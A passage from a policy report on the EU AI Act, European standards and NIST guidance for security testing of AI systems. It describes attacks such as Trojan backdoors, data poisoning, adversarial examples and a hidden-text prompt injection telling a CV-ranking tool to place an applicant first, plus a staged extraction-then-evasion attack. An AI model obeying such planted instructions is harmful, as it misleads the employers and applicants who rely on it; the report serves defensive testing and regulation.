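For products such as medical devices, the July 2026 regulation strengthened these checks. Jacobs and colleagues had criticised the original Act because some product laws let an assessor examine the AI system without examining the organisation behind it. They also warned that the Commission's proposed amendment would add an assessment of the organisation but drop the guaranteed access to data, tests and the model. The adopted regulation keeps that access and adds both the assessment of the quality management system and the later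 audits.

### Meeting Article 15 through other laws

A provider can satisfy the cybersecurity part of Article 15 through either of two other EU laws. If either law let the provider ignore attacks on the model, much of the duty to test would disappear.

One way to meet the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements is through the Cyber Resilience Act. Its Article 12, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 1 (Art. 1 - 12)*, deems a high-risk AI product to meet the requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act if the product has the security properties listed in the Cyber Resilience Act, the manufacturer has the required processes for handling vulnerabilities, and the manufacturer's declaration of conformity shows the level of protection that Article 15 requires. The law firm Hannes Snellman gives 11 December 2027 as the date Article 12 starts to apply, nine days after the AI Act's rules for Annex III systems.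 The Cyber Resilience Act doesn't cover medical devices or cars, so the maker of a surgical robot cannot rely on Article 12.

The Cyber Resilience Act calls for regular security tests but does not require testing with adversarial examples or searching for Trojans. According to its recitals 54 and 55 (EUR-Lex), the manufacturer assesses its own risks, decides which of the required product properties are relevant, and justifies any it leaves out. A manufacturer could use that freedom to leave out testing the model against attacks.

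Recital 77 of the AI Act and the condition about the declaration should prevent that for a high-risk AI system. Under the recital, which only guides interpretation, the risk assessment should consider data poisoning and adversarial attacks. The condition is binding, and a manufacturer can hardly meet it without testing the model against attack. The better reading is therefore that the route changes the paperwork but not the need for attack tests. A provider that reads only the new Article 42(3) could miss this, because the paragraph refers to the conditions without repeating them.

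The first standard under the Cyber Resilience Act does little to settle the matter. It was published on 18 November and sets out generic principles, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), and more than 30 other standards are in preparation. The announcement gives smart locks, browsers and password managers as example products and does not mention attacks on AI models. The Commission also planned guidelines on how the two Acts fit together, according to a Commission document on IPEX, a platform where EU parliaments exchange documents.

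The other route is a certificate under the EU Cybersecurity Act of 2019, which created a framework for voluntary certification schemes. According to the European Commission's *Article 42* page, a system with such a certificate is presumed to conform with Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, but only "in so far as" the certificate covers them. A certificate for a server's encryption would not cover a computer vision model running on that server, so the provider would still have to test the model. If a scheme did cover adversarial examples, it would have to specify the attacks, which the AI Act does not do.

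These certificates also carry an assurance level, which the consolidated Cybersecurity Act on EUR-Lex (2025) defines as a basis for confidence that a product meets the security requirements of a specific scheme. A high level therefore indicates a more thorough evaluation against those requirements but does not add to them. If a scheme does not cover AI attacks, its "high" certificate is no better evidence about Trojans than its "basic" one.

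Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 122* page shows that neither a cybersecurity certificate nor compliance with the Cyber Resilience Act replaces tests of accuracy or of tolerance for ordinary faults.

The European Commission presented a plan for AI and cybersecurity in July 2026. According to its web page *EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence*, updated that November, the Commission will increase capacity to evaluate AI models before they enter the market and provide a secure platform where organisations in sectors such as health, energy and finance can test AI. The page does not propose a certification scheme for AI, but better public testing facilities could still help notified bodies, many of which will be new to this work.

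### Who is qualified to assess

The number of notified bodies designated under the AI Act is hard to establish. Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* reports that some member states are behind in appointing the authorities that designate bodies for AI-enabled medical devices. Even a competent laboratory cannot apply for designation until its member state has appointed an authority.

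The 2026 regulation temporarily eases the shortage by letting bodies that already assess products under Section A laws assess the AI in those products too. Their existing approval must show that they meet four paragraphs of the AI Act's conditions for notified bodies, and they must apply for designation under the Act by 28 January 2028. According to a recital, the arrangement lasts 18 months from 27 July 2026.

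Products in Section A need not comply until 2 August 2028, six months after the January 2028 deadline. The temporary power helps manufacturers who want an early assessment, but it may lapse before the rush begins. The article requires only an *application* by the deadline, so a body still waiting for a decision might keep its power. The recital suggests otherwise, which matters to any manufacturer with a certificate from such a body.

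Each designation will specify what a body is competent to assess. The new Annex XIV contains 11 codes for product types, three for biometric systems and eight for AI technologies. A body that wants to assess software that reads X-rays would need the code for medical devices and the one for AI that processes images and video. Other technology codes cover text, audio, generative AI and "agentic AI", meaning systems that act with some independence.

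None of the 22 codes refers to security testing. A body with the image code might employ radiology specialists but no one who has built an adversarial example. The Act's general conditions on competence still apply, so a designating authority could ask about attack testing, but a provider choosing a body from the list could not tell from the codes whether the authority had asked.

The Commission's AI Office is now also responsible for third-party assessments, before sale, of certain systems it supervises, mainly those that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and those in very large online platforms. This will mostly concern biometric systems, because the Office's supervision of systems built on a company's own model excludes Annex I products, and most Annex III systems need no third-party assessment. A likely case is an emotion-recognition tool built on the developer's own multimodal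 model. The Commission must delegate the assessments to notified bodies, which the provider pays directly, and it can withdraw the delegation at once if a body performs badly.

Machinery now follows its own law instead. Jacobs and colleagues note that this law already requires third-party assessment for safety functions that rely on self-evolving machine learning. The Commission must carry over some of the AI Act's provisions into it, including Article 15 and several duties on quality management and monitoring, but Annex VII is not among them. Any right to examine the weights of a robot arm's model will therefore have to come from machinery law, even though the arm may contain the same kind of classifier as a medical device.

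### What a provider gains by testing

Access to the EU market is the most direct incentive to test, because a provider cannot lawfully sell a high-risk system there without a conformity assessment. This incentive is strong when a notified body can refuse a certificate. When a provider assesses itself, weak tests have no consequences for it unless an authority, a customer or an attacker finds the weakness.

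Annex VII lets a provider choose its notified body, so the provider can also look for a lenient one. It must declare only that it has not lodged the same application with another body. Jacobs and colleagues report that other scholars have criticised the reliance on private assessors under contract to the companies they assess. Accreditation and the risk of losing their designation discourage notified bodies from being lenient.

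Fines give self-assessing providers a further reason to test. Article 99(4) allows fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaches of providers' duties. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Member State Transposition Status Tracker 2026* gives the same ceiling for deployers, the organisations that use AI systems. For small and medium-sized companies the ceiling is the lower of the two amounts, and the 2026 regulation extends this to somewhat larger firms. That regulation also makes suppliers liable to fines if they fail to agree with a provider on the information and technical access it needs.

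Suppose attack testing costs €100,000. A provider with a turnover of €200 million faces a maximum fine of €15 million. If it considered only that fine, testing would be worth the cost if it lowered the probability of being fined by at least 0.67 percentage points (100,000 ÷ 15,000,000). For a provider with a turnover of €5 million, the maximum is €150,000, so testing would have to lower the probability by at least 67 points. Actual fines will often be well below the maximum, which weakens the incentive further. The threat of fines alone therefore gives a small company little reason to pay for a thorough search for Trojans, even if its CV tool ranks many applicants.

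Developers of systems under the AI Office's supervision face more pressure. The Office may order access to a system, inspect premises and appoint outside experts. If a company refuses to cooperate, the Office can impose daily penalties of up to 5 percent of its average daily income or turnover.

Testing also has a legal downside. If a test attack succeeds, the signed report stays in the technical file, where an authority can later read it. A provider that finds a serious weakness must repair it, justify the remaining risk or delay the sale. Some providers may therefore prefer not to test. But a file without attack tests is evidence that the provider neglected its duty, so these providers are more likely to run easy tests than none.

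The presumption of conformity has a similar effect. A provider gains it by doing what a harmonised standard describes, and gains no additional presumption by running a harder attack. A demanding standard is therefore an efficient way to make many companies test well. But if the standard leaves out Trojans, a company that searches for them spends more than its competitors for the same legal benefit.

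Jacobs and colleagues warn that CE marking does not protect a provider from product liability claims, and advise providers to consider the blind spots of the assessment procedures. The risk of such claims gives the maker of a surgical robot a reason to test more than the standard requires. It offers less protection to job applicants rejected by a manipulated CV tool, because EU product liability law covers harm such as injury and property damage, but not the loss of a job opportunity.

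Customers can demand more than the law requires. A hospital or bank could refuse to buy a system unless it reaches a set accuracy under a named attack, and a large buyer might insist on running its own test. Buyers can start from the instructions for use, which must state the level of cybersecurity that the provider tested. But few employers buying a CV-screening tool will know that an image test with a perturbation limit of 1/255 is easy to pass, or what the equivalent limit would be for text.

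The exemption for unchanged designs already on sale makes it easy to delay testing. A company with a nearly finished Annex III system has good reason to release it before 2 December 2027 and leave the attack tests until the next version.

The rules create these incentives, but how providers respond to them has to be studied separately. Surveys before December 2027 can record how providers prepare for the high-risk duties, but not whether they comply. After that date, researchers could use the exempt designs as a comparison group, attacking old and new versions of similar products to see which resist better. They would have to account for other reasons newer models may be more robust, and they would need access to the products, since providers do not have to publish their technical files.

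## Which tests do the European standards call for?

A draft European standard, prEN 18282, contains requirements for testing high-risk AI systems against poisoning and adversarial attacks, but it has no legal effect yet. In October 2026, EN 18286 became the first standard to gain legal effect under the AI Act, but it covers quality management. As of December 2026, providers therefore still choose their own tests for adversarial examples and Trojans.

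### How a standard makes a duty checkable

Since 1985, EU product laws have generally set out "essential requirements" and left the technical details to standards. The European Commission described the process for AI in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The Commission requests a standard, and two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, write it through a joint committee, JTC 21. Commission officials attend as observers without a vote. If the Commission finds that the standard meets the law's requirements, it publishes the reference in the Official Journal, which triggers the presumption of conformity. The European Parliament or a member state can still object, and the Commission may then restrict or withdraw the reference.

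Article 15(5) requires a tool that ranks CVs to be "resilient" against attack, but competent testers could easily disagree about whether a given tool meets this requirement. A standard can specify which attacks to run, what the attacker knows, how much the attacker may change, and how often an attack may succeed before the tool fails the test. Two laboratories that test the same tool should then reach roughly the same result.

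According to *Lost in Vagueness*, the Commission's request to CEN and CENELEC calls for concrete, verifiable specifications that include testing procedures. Where a standard cannot cover every intended purpose, it should at least offer a range of technical options and guidance on applying them. A standard that only required providers to test "appropriately" would not meet the request.

The Commission can reject a weak standard but cannot rewrite it. Its reply to the Ombudsman states that it has no power to interfere in a standard's technical content if the standard follows the proper procedure and matches the law. Seven Commission officials follow JTC 21's work, but the reply describes two of them as less actively involved, including the one from the cybersecurity policy unit.

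### Where the standards stand

CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026. It became applicable on 14 October, after the Commission published its reference, according to Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of digital regulation. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* describes it as the first standard published in support of the AI Act and ties it mainly to Article 17, which requires providers to have a quality management system. The system must include written test procedures and specify how often to run them. A provider that follows EN 18286 can therefore show it has a procedure for choosing attack tests, but it gains no presumption that its model would pass them.

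The cybersecurity draft is further behind. CEN-CENELEC opened it for comment by national standards bodies (the enquiry stage) on 7 May 2026, more than eight months after the due date in the catalogue entry. The entry lists 12 January 2027 for publication, and the text can still change before then.

EN 18286 took 94 days from adoption to legal effect. If the cybersecurity standard comes out on schedule and takes as long, it will have legal effect from mid-April 2027, about seven and a half months before the rules for Annex III systems apply. A provider that waits for the final version would have to run the tests, repair any weaknesses and test again in that time. Starting from the draft is safer, though the provider may have to repeat some work.

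### What the cybersecurity draft covers

Anyone can read the contents list, introduction, scope and many of the definitions in CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) for free, but readers must pay for the requirements. The free pages show which subjects the draft covers and how it defines the attacks, but not what a provider must do about each one.

Some of the draft's definitions would fill gaps in the Act. The Act does not clearly cover a Trojan that an attacker inserts by editing a finished model's weights. The draft's definition of model poisoning includes manipulation of model parameters, and a note to it mentions hidden behaviour and backdoors, so a provider that follows the standard could hardly treat such a Trojan as out of scope. The draft also defines "model flaw", which the Act does not define, as a weakness in a model's design, configuration or implementation that an attacker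 exploits.

The definition of data poisoning is also wider than the Act's, because it includes tampering with data that a system looks up while in use. An attacker who plants a false document in a chatbot's reference library would be poisoning data under this definition, even if nobody trains a model on that document.

The draft defines adversarial examples more narrowly than the Act. It limits them to inputs with a "small perturbation" compared with a typical or expected input, whereas the Act covers any input designed to cause a mistake. Whether a sticker on a stop sign counts as small depends on how one measures the change. The draft separately defines "model evasion" as an attack that alters a system's correct behaviour on particular inputs, which clearly includes stickers. The section on protective measures covers both terms, but the section on tests is headed only "Adversarial testing".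 A provider that relied on the "small perturbation" definition could leave stickers out of its tests.

Before choosing any measures, a provider works through finding the system's vulnerabilities (clause 7), identifying the threats that could exploit them (clause 8), and deciding which of the resulting risks are relevant and which to accept (clause 9). For the CV tool, a vulnerability might be that the software reads text invisible to a human. The threat would be an applicant who hides such text, and the risk would combine the probability and harm of an unqualified person reaching the shortlist. These steps produce much of a threat model. They also give the provider considerable influence over the tests, because a provider is unlikely to test for a threat it has dismissed as irrelevant.

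Clause 10, which covers the measures, has separate sections on data poisoning, model poisoning, evasion, confidentiality attacks and model flaws. Each section is divided according to the Act's five verbs, from "prevent" to "control". This structure supports the reading that the Act calls for measures of every kind, where appropriate. A provider that has only hardened its model against altered inputs would have nothing to enter under four of the five headings for evasion.

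Clause 10.6, on threats to generative models, is shorter, at about a page at most, and has no such subdivisions. The hidden text in a CV may fall under this clause. If the ranking tool uses a language model and the text contains an instruction to rank the applicant first, the attack fits the draft's definition of indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker embeds instructions in data that the system later processes. None of the headings in the testing clause mentions prompt injection.

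The introduction also lets providers use an alternative if a listed technique is "not reasonably attainable", as long as they justify it in the technical documentation. This is sensible for a young field, but providers could use it to avoid searching for Trojans. A provider might argue that no mature detector exists for its type of model and rely on supplier checks instead. An assessor would then have to judge that argument, so the standard would not have settled the disagreement.

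### The tests in the draft

Clause 11, on verification and testing, covers most of what a test needs to settle:

| Question | Heading in the draft |
|---|---|
| When should the provider test? | 11.2 Life cycle triggers |
| Does the system resist poisoning? | 11.4 Poisoning resistance testing |
| Which adversarial attacks matter? | 11.5.2 Identification of relevant adversarial attacks |
| How should the provider run them? | 11.5.3 Test design and execution |
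| What does the attacker know? | 11.5.4 Attacker knowledge assumptions |
| How far may the attacker change an input? | No separate heading |
| What happens when attacks are combined? | 11.8 Composite and red-team testing |
| What counts as a pass? | 11.9 Acceptance criteria |

**Poisoning.** The heading "poisoning resistance testing" could describe either of two experiments. In one, the provider adds its own poisoned examples to the training data, such as stop signs with yellow stickers and the wrong label, and measures how well its cleaning and training methods limit their effect. In the other, it checks the finished model for a Trojan that someone else may have planted. A provider could do well in the first and still ship a Trojan inherited from a downloaded component. The heading fits the first better, but the free pages do not show whether clause 11.4 requires either or both.

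**Adversarial examples.** The word "identification" in clause 11.5.2 suggests that providers select the attacks relevant to their systems, perhaps from a list, rather than running a fixed set. That makes sense for a standard that covers both surgical robots and CV tools. The heading of clause 11.5.4 is encouraging, because a test result means little unless the reader knows whether the tester had the model's weights. It is not public whether the clause requires a white-box test or only requires providers to state what access they assumed. This matters because a provider could meet the weaker requirement by reporting that it had attacked the system without the weights and failed.

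**Red-teaming.** Separate tests can miss an attack that works in stages. Suppose an attacker sends the CV tool thousands of queries, uses the answers to train a copy whose weights the attacker can see, and then develops altered CVs on that copy. The tool might pass a confidentiality test because the copy is imperfect, and pass a black-box evasion test because the tester had few queries, yet still be fooled by the altered CVs. Clause 11.8 puts composite testing and red-teaming under one heading, but how much of either it requires is not public.

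**Acceptance criteria.** The draft's scope includes "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure achieves its goal. In the edition listed in *Artificial intelligence* (2026), from the German standards body DIN, clause 11 runs from page 36 to page 40, and the acceptance criteria for tests share page 40 with red-team testing and the first three sections of clause 12. A passage that short can hardly set separate limits for photographs, text and sound in every high-risk use. It could state a general rule, or require the provider to set limits in advance, as Article 9(8) of the Act already does. If it does only the latter, two equally weak systems could get different results because their providers chose different limits.

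### Other standards on robustness and security

JTC 21 is preparing a companion draft, prEN 18229-2, on accuracy and robustness. It is the second part of a planned "AI trustworthiness framework" and relates to the parts of Article 15 on ordinary errors and faults. *Lost in Vagueness* mentions the framework among the planned standards and concludes that neither existing nor planned robustness standards appear detailed enough to meet the Commission's request. The paper dates from 2025, so the final text may still turn out to be detailed enough.

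Several other documents cover similar ground:

| Document | Subject | Does it contain a test method? |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 | Robustness of neural networks | An overview of methods, without a prescribed test |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Formal methods for neural networks | Yes, for mathematical proofs of robustness |
| ISO/IEC 24029-3 | Adversarial robustness and changes in data | Planned, according to *Lost in Vagueness* |
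| ISO/IEC 27090 | Security threats to AI systems | Guidance on threats, with no pass mark |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Baseline security for AI models and systems | A duty to test before release, with no prescribed attack |

The 24029 series comes closest to adversarial testing, but it covers only neural networks, so a credit-scoring system built from decision trees would fall outside it. Part 1 distinguishes three kinds of methods: statistical methods, which measure how far performance drops; formal proofs; and empirical methods, which are based on experiments and expert judgement. In 2025 it was the only part CEN and CENELEC had adopted. It is a technical report and gives no presumption of conformity under the AI Act, although *Lost in Vagueness* calls it a harmonised standard in one place.

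ISO/IEC 27090 was still a draft in May 2026, when prEN 18282 adapted its definitions of data poisoning and model theft. The Commission addressed its AI Act request to CEN and CENELEC, not to ETSI, the third official European standards organisation. Following ETSI's EN 304 223 therefore does not create a presumption that a system meets Article 15, though it is useful evidence of good practice.

### What providers can use meanwhile

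Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA (2025), has published one of the more practical substitutes, a non-binding cybersecurity guideline meant for use until harmonised standards are ready. It is based on a pilot of the country's regulatory sandbox, in which companies try out compliance under official supervision. For each vulnerability, the guideline lists controls, many of which a data scientist could start implementing immediately.

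One worked example is a system that records attendance by recognising employees' faces or other biometric data. One risk identified in the analysis is that a user could alter the labels in the training data so that the system associates that user with a colleague's name. To catch altered labels, the guideline suggests comparing each record with its nearest neighbours, the records most similar to it. If a photograph is labelled "Maria" but nine of the ten photographs most similar to it are labelled "Jan", somebody should check the "Maria" label.

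The example also uses STRIP, a technique for finding Trojan triggers. A tester blends an image with several others and checks whether the model's answer changes. The answer usually changes if the image is clean, because the blending covers up the face, but it tends to stay the same if the image contains a trigger, because the model responds only to the trigger. STRIP can only flag a trigger that is present in the images tested, so running it on clean training data will not expose a Trojan that came with a downloaded model.

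Another control on the list, RONI (reject on negative impact), removes training data that makes the model less accurate. It can work against an attacker trying to degrade the model, but it is poorly suited to Trojans. The poisoning in the *BadNets* digit experiments barely affected accuracy on clean images, so a filter that checks for lost accuracy would have found almost nothing.

For adversarial examples, AESIA recommends that one team build the model while another attacks it with full, partial and no knowledge of how it works. It names free tools, including IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox and Foolbox. This advice is more specific than anything in the Act or in the free pages of prEN 18282, and a small company could follow it.

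Some of the defences the guideline recommends are weaker than their inclusion suggests. One is defensive distillation, which trains a second model on the first model's output probabilities to make it less sensitive to small input changes. Carlini and Wagner broke this defence in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, first released in 2016. A provider could therefore use a recommended defence and gain little protection. The attack tests are more valuable than the list of defences because they can reveal when a defence fails.

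The guideline also sets no required detection rate for its poisoning controls. It calls for providers to apply STRIP but doesn't specify how many planted triggers STRIP should catch or how many false alarms are tolerable. Providers have to set those figures themselves, as they do under the Act.

### Can one standard fit every system?

*Lost in Vagueness* argues that a general standard cannot set useful robustness requirements, because robustness is not a fixed property of a system. A requirement has to specify which aspect of performance should stay stable and under which changes, and both depend on the use, the data and the type of model. In the paper's example, a self-driving car needs protection from deliberate attacks, while a model that forecasts the spread of a virus may not.

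The paper compares two studies of neural networks that detect disease in medical images. In the first, researchers tested a network that detects kidney cancer in tissue slides against six attacks, each at three strengths, and reported attack success rates. In the second, researchers trained a network to detect signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen, then tested it on American X-rays with no attacker. Both studies measured ROC-AUC, a score on which 1.0 means perfect separation of sick from healthy and 0.5 means guessing. But a high score in one study would be weak evidence of how the system would have done in the other.

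The comparison shows that researchers test similar systems in very different ways, but it is weaker evidence that regulators should allow this, because the two teams were investigating different questions. A hospital using the tuberculosis network could face an insurance fraudster who alters X-rays, and a hospital using the cancer network could buy a new scanner that produces unfamiliar images. Under Article 15, the provider of either system would have to consider both problems. A general standard could reasonably require every provider to do so, even if it left the details open.

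The argument is much stronger for numerical limits, because even among images the right limit depends on what an attacker could do without being noticed. The Commission's Joint Research Centre favours a few general standards, with sector-specific rules only where strictly necessary, but it also expects the standards to be "sufficiently prescriptive and clear". *Lost in Vagueness* describes this combination as hardly feasible.

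To address this, the paper proposes several layers of guidance. General standards would define terms and principles, and standards for each field would list the disturbances relevant to it. The standards organisations would also maintain a repository of recommended tests, benchmarks and sandboxes, and providers could propose new methods for it between official updates. A maker of X-ray software could then look up suitable attacks instead of deriving them from an abstract definition.

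The repository would help tests keep up as attacks improve, but the paper proposes that it be purely informative, so a provider would gain no presumption of conformity from using a newer and harder attack. If the repository could instead change what a provider must do to earn that presumption, new requirements would take effect without the Commission's assessment. Providers who contribute methods would also have an interest in recommending tests that their own products pass.

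There is a good case for keeping the general standards flexible. They are easier to maintain than dozens of separate ones, and they do not tie providers to an attack that researchers have already surpassed. Flexibility also need not mean that results become impossible to compare. A standard could leave the budget open but require providers to report results at several budgets. For the linear stop-sign model described earlier, such a report would look like this:

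| Budget per colour value | Score after the attack | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 0.38 | Stop sign |
| 4/255 | 0.02 | Stop sign |
| 5/255 | −0.10 | Speed limit |
| 8/255 | −0.46 | Speed limit |

A provider that reported only the first row could describe the model as robust. With all four rows, a buyer can see that the model fails between 4/255 and 5/255 and decide whether that is robust enough. The standard would then specify the form of the evidence without setting one limit for every product.

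*Lost in Vagueness* mostly discusses robustness standards and appeared before the enquiry on prEN 18282, the cybersecurity draft, so its criticism does not directly address that draft. However, the draft's acceptance criteria are brief, which suggests that it may have the same problem.

### Who writes the standards

If the final acceptance criteria are lenient, outsiders will find it hard to learn why. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy, complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025 about how CEN and CENELEC develop AI standards. It wanted the Commission to publish the affiliations of the experts involved, make consultants name their clients, and release minutes and working documents. In August, the Commission told the group that it had no documents showing the experts' affiliations and did not directly receive the agendas and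 minutes.

Euronews (2025) reported the group's own research on the national committees working on AI standards in three countries. Experts representing corporate interests made up 56 percent of the members in France, 50 percent in the United Kingdom and 58 percent in the Netherlands. These figures do not describe JTC 21 itself or show that anyone weakened a test. Companies also employ many of the people who know how to attack a model, but they would pay for stricter tests, which is a good reason to make their part in the drafting public.

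The European Ombudsman found no maladministration in its decision of 25 November 2026, summarised in its *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). It concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable and that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them. The Ombudsman still encouraged the Commission to press those bodies for more openness and made a series of non-binding suggestions.

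Researchers have a stronger legal claim to the finished text, because the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing finished and approved harmonised standards. The European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026) notes that the court did not decide whether the same applies to minutes or lists of participants. Once the Commission cites the cybersecurity standard, researchers should therefore be able to obtain its acceptance criteria and check them against known attacks, but they may not be able to find out who proposed the criteria or which stricter versions the committee rejected.

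## What do NIST's publications ask for, and what gives them force?

NIST defines terms for attacks on AI, advises organisations to evaluate the security of their systems, and offers free testing software. It does not require any particular attack, perturbation budget or pass mark in tests for adversarial examples or Trojans. Private companies do not have to follow NIST's advice, though a law, regulator or contract may give them reason to.

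On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). NIST's newer documents therefore refer to "SI", while older ones keep their original wording. The new term does not mean that a document covers only very capable systems.

### A common vocabulary

The NIST publication closest to the subject is *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2 E2025), a taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues. It sorts attacks by type of AI system, life-cycle stage, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The systems are either predictive, such as a traffic-sign classifier, or generative, such as a chatbot.

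Someone attacking a predictive system may want to make it unavailable, force wrong outputs (an "integrity violation") or extract private information. Attackers mostly use adversarial examples and Trojans to force wrong outputs. The table shows where these attacks fall in the scheme, with the nearest term in Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act.

| NIST's term and number | Stage | What the attacker controls | Nearest term in Article 15(5) |
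|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion (022) | Deployment | Inputs to the finished model | Adversarial examples |
| Black-box evasion (025) | Deployment | Queries to the model | Adversarial examples |
| Backdoor poisoning (023) | Training and deployment | Training data and later inputs | Data poisoning |
| Clean-label backdoor (021) | Training and deployment | The same, except for the labels | Data poisoning |
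| Model poisoning (026) | Training | The model's parameters | Model poisoning, or perhaps a model flaw |
| Supply-chain model poisoning (051) | Training, through a supplier | A component that others will use | Model poisoning |

The index contains 23 numbered classes of attack, 15 of which apply to predictive systems. The numbers help because the same term can describe different attacks. Model poisoning has one number when the attacker wants to make a system unusable, another when the attacker wants wrong outputs, and a third when the tampering comes through a supplier. If a test report mentions only "model poisoning", the reader can't tell which of these was tested. The report should also give the edition, since the publication by Vassilev and colleagues has a June 2025 erratum notice for the page where the predictive index begins.

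The list of capabilities is useful for finding gaps in a test plan. Checking labels could have exposed the tampering in *BadNets*, but it would find nothing wrong in a clean-label attack, where the attacker cannot change the labels. An attacker can also plant a Trojan by altering the training code, particularly when a developer outsources the training. Inspecting the data may not reveal that attack either.

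NIST's definition of a white-box attack also covers an attacker who knows which defences protect the model. Suppose a company puts a filter in front of its sign classifier. A tester who has the model's weights but ignores the filter has not tested the worst case, because a real attacker might design an image that both passes the filter and fools the classifier.

The taxonomy excludes ordinary design flaws, such as poor accuracy, and leaves conventional attacks on servers and software to other cybersecurity guides. A provider has to deal with both as well. A company could work through all 23 classes and still have no evidence that it has addressed the errors and faults that Article 15(4) of the AI Act covers.

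The NIST document by Vassilev and colleagues also contains no test procedure. They decline to recommend an acceptable level of risk because that depends heavily on the use. They add that the document creates no "defense under any law". A company can quote it correctly and describe attacks clearly without having tested its system against any of them.

Vassilev and colleagues released a draft of the next edition, SP 2400-102, on 9 November 2026, with comments due by 18 December. NIST (2026) says it focuses on attacks on agentic systems, and the draft adds a separate index for these attacks. Like the current edition, it is meant to inform other standards and future practice guides.

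### How far to trust the defences

Cryptographers can often prove that a method is secure under stated conditions. Vassilev and colleagues point out that widely used machine-learning algorithms have no comparable proofs, and that researchers have started to prove limits on what common defences can achieve. Vassilev and colleagues also call many advances in defence "empirical and limited in nature". Developers adopt these defences because they appear to work, and a new attack may defeat them.

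In June, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that extends to AI the logic of Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 that some true mathematical statements cannot be proved within a given system of rules. NIST presents the result as support for continuously monitoring and updating AI systems. The theorem is too general to predict how often a company's CV-ranking tool will fail next month, but it does support dating every attack test and planning the next one.

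### Advice to test

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, released in January 2023, recommends testing AI systems. The framework is voluntary, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page. It has four functions: Govern (policies and responsibilities), Map (the setting and possible harms), Measure (evaluation) and Manage (what to do about the risks).

Item 2.7 under Measure, the most relevant to attacks, calls on organisations to evaluate and document an AI system's security and resilience. Elsewhere the framework lists adversarial examples and data poisoning as common security concerns, so a company that checked only passwords and servers would be reading the item too narrowly. The accompanying Playbook suggests red-team exercises under adversarial conditions, but NIST lets organisations use as many or as few of its suggestions as apply to them.

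The neighbouring Measures 2.5 and 2.6 also affect how a company should report the results. Under Measure 2.5, the company should show that the system is valid and reliable, and document how far its performance carries over to conditions other than those it was developed under. Under Measure 2.6, it should evaluate safety regularly, show that the remaining risk is within the company's tolerance, and make sure the system can fail safely. If a sign classifier was tested only on clear photographs, the company would need to state that limitation under Measure 2.5, regardless of the classifier's score under attack.

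Each organisation chooses its own tolerance, so two companies can follow the framework and reach different decisions from the same test result. If 8 percent of hidden-text attacks succeed against each company's CV tool, a company that tolerates 10 percent can release its tool, while one that tolerates 5 percent has more work to do.

NIST is revising the framework, but version 1.0 remains the latest final text. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) carries a notice that the White House, in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change. None of those topics is relevant to attack testing. On 9 December, NIST (2026) released a draft of version 2.0 for public comment, called the SI Risk Management Framework. A diagram in the draft shows the same four functions.

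### Running a test on Dioptra

Dioptra is NIST's free, open-source platform for testing AI models. It helps testers keep track of the many settings that affect the result of an attack test.

To test the sign classifier, a tester first registers small Python programs called plugins. One might load the model, another load the photographs, a third alter each photograph, and a fourth count the errors. The tester then writes an "entry point", which sets the order of the plugins and the settings that can change between runs, such as the budget ε. After adding the entry point to an experiment, the tester submits a job to a queue. A worker program runs the job, and Dioptra stores the settings, scores and output files.

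Testing a model at perturbation budgets of 1/255, 4/255 and 8/255 would take three Dioptra jobs that differ in one setting. Dioptra keeps snapshots of the plugins and entry points, so a colleague or an outside auditor can rerun a job and check whether the score is the same. NIST intends the platform for developers, buyers and auditors.

Dioptra does not make a weak attack stronger. If the tester supplies a plugin that adds random noise, Dioptra will produce an orderly, repeatable record of the test, but the results will provide little evidence of how the system would perform against a deliberate attacker. An auditor therefore needs to look at the attack plugin as well as the final score. Dioptra also does not set a limit on how many errors are acceptable.

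### Controls and profiles

NIST's work on AI security controls could eventually turn the taxonomy into more specific instructions. SP 800-53 is its catalogue of security and privacy controls, meaning safeguards such as access limits, supplier checks and penetration testing. An overlay adapts the catalogue to one kind of system, so an AI overlay could specify that penetration testing of a classifier must include altered images.

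NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* lists five planned use cases: generative assistants, predictive systems, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. The controls will protect components such as training data, test data and model weights, and NIST plans to draw on the 2025 attack taxonomy when writing them. The CV tool would probably come under the predictive overlay, and its maker might also need the developer overlay.

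Progress has been slow. NIST aimed to issue the first public draft early in the US fiscal year 2026, which ended in September. When it last updated the project page, on 20 October, the newest text there was still its *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026), an annotated outline for predictive AI from January. Companies can use the outline to prepare, but they can't yet show that they meet a finished overlay.

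For the developer overlay, NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2025) proposes mapping SP 800-53 to SP 800-218A, which covers secure software development for generative AI, and to AI 800-1, a draft on managing the misuse of powerful models. This would save developers work, though misuse by a model's own user is a different problem from an outsider secretly changing what the model does.

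NIST's *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025), a preliminary draft, is broader. It applies NIST's Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 to securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and countering attackers who use AI. It follows the framework's list of outcomes, which are results an organisation should achieve, such as identifying and recording the vulnerabilities in its systems. The organisation chooses the method, so it might look for vulnerabilities by attacking its model or by reading its supplier's documentation.

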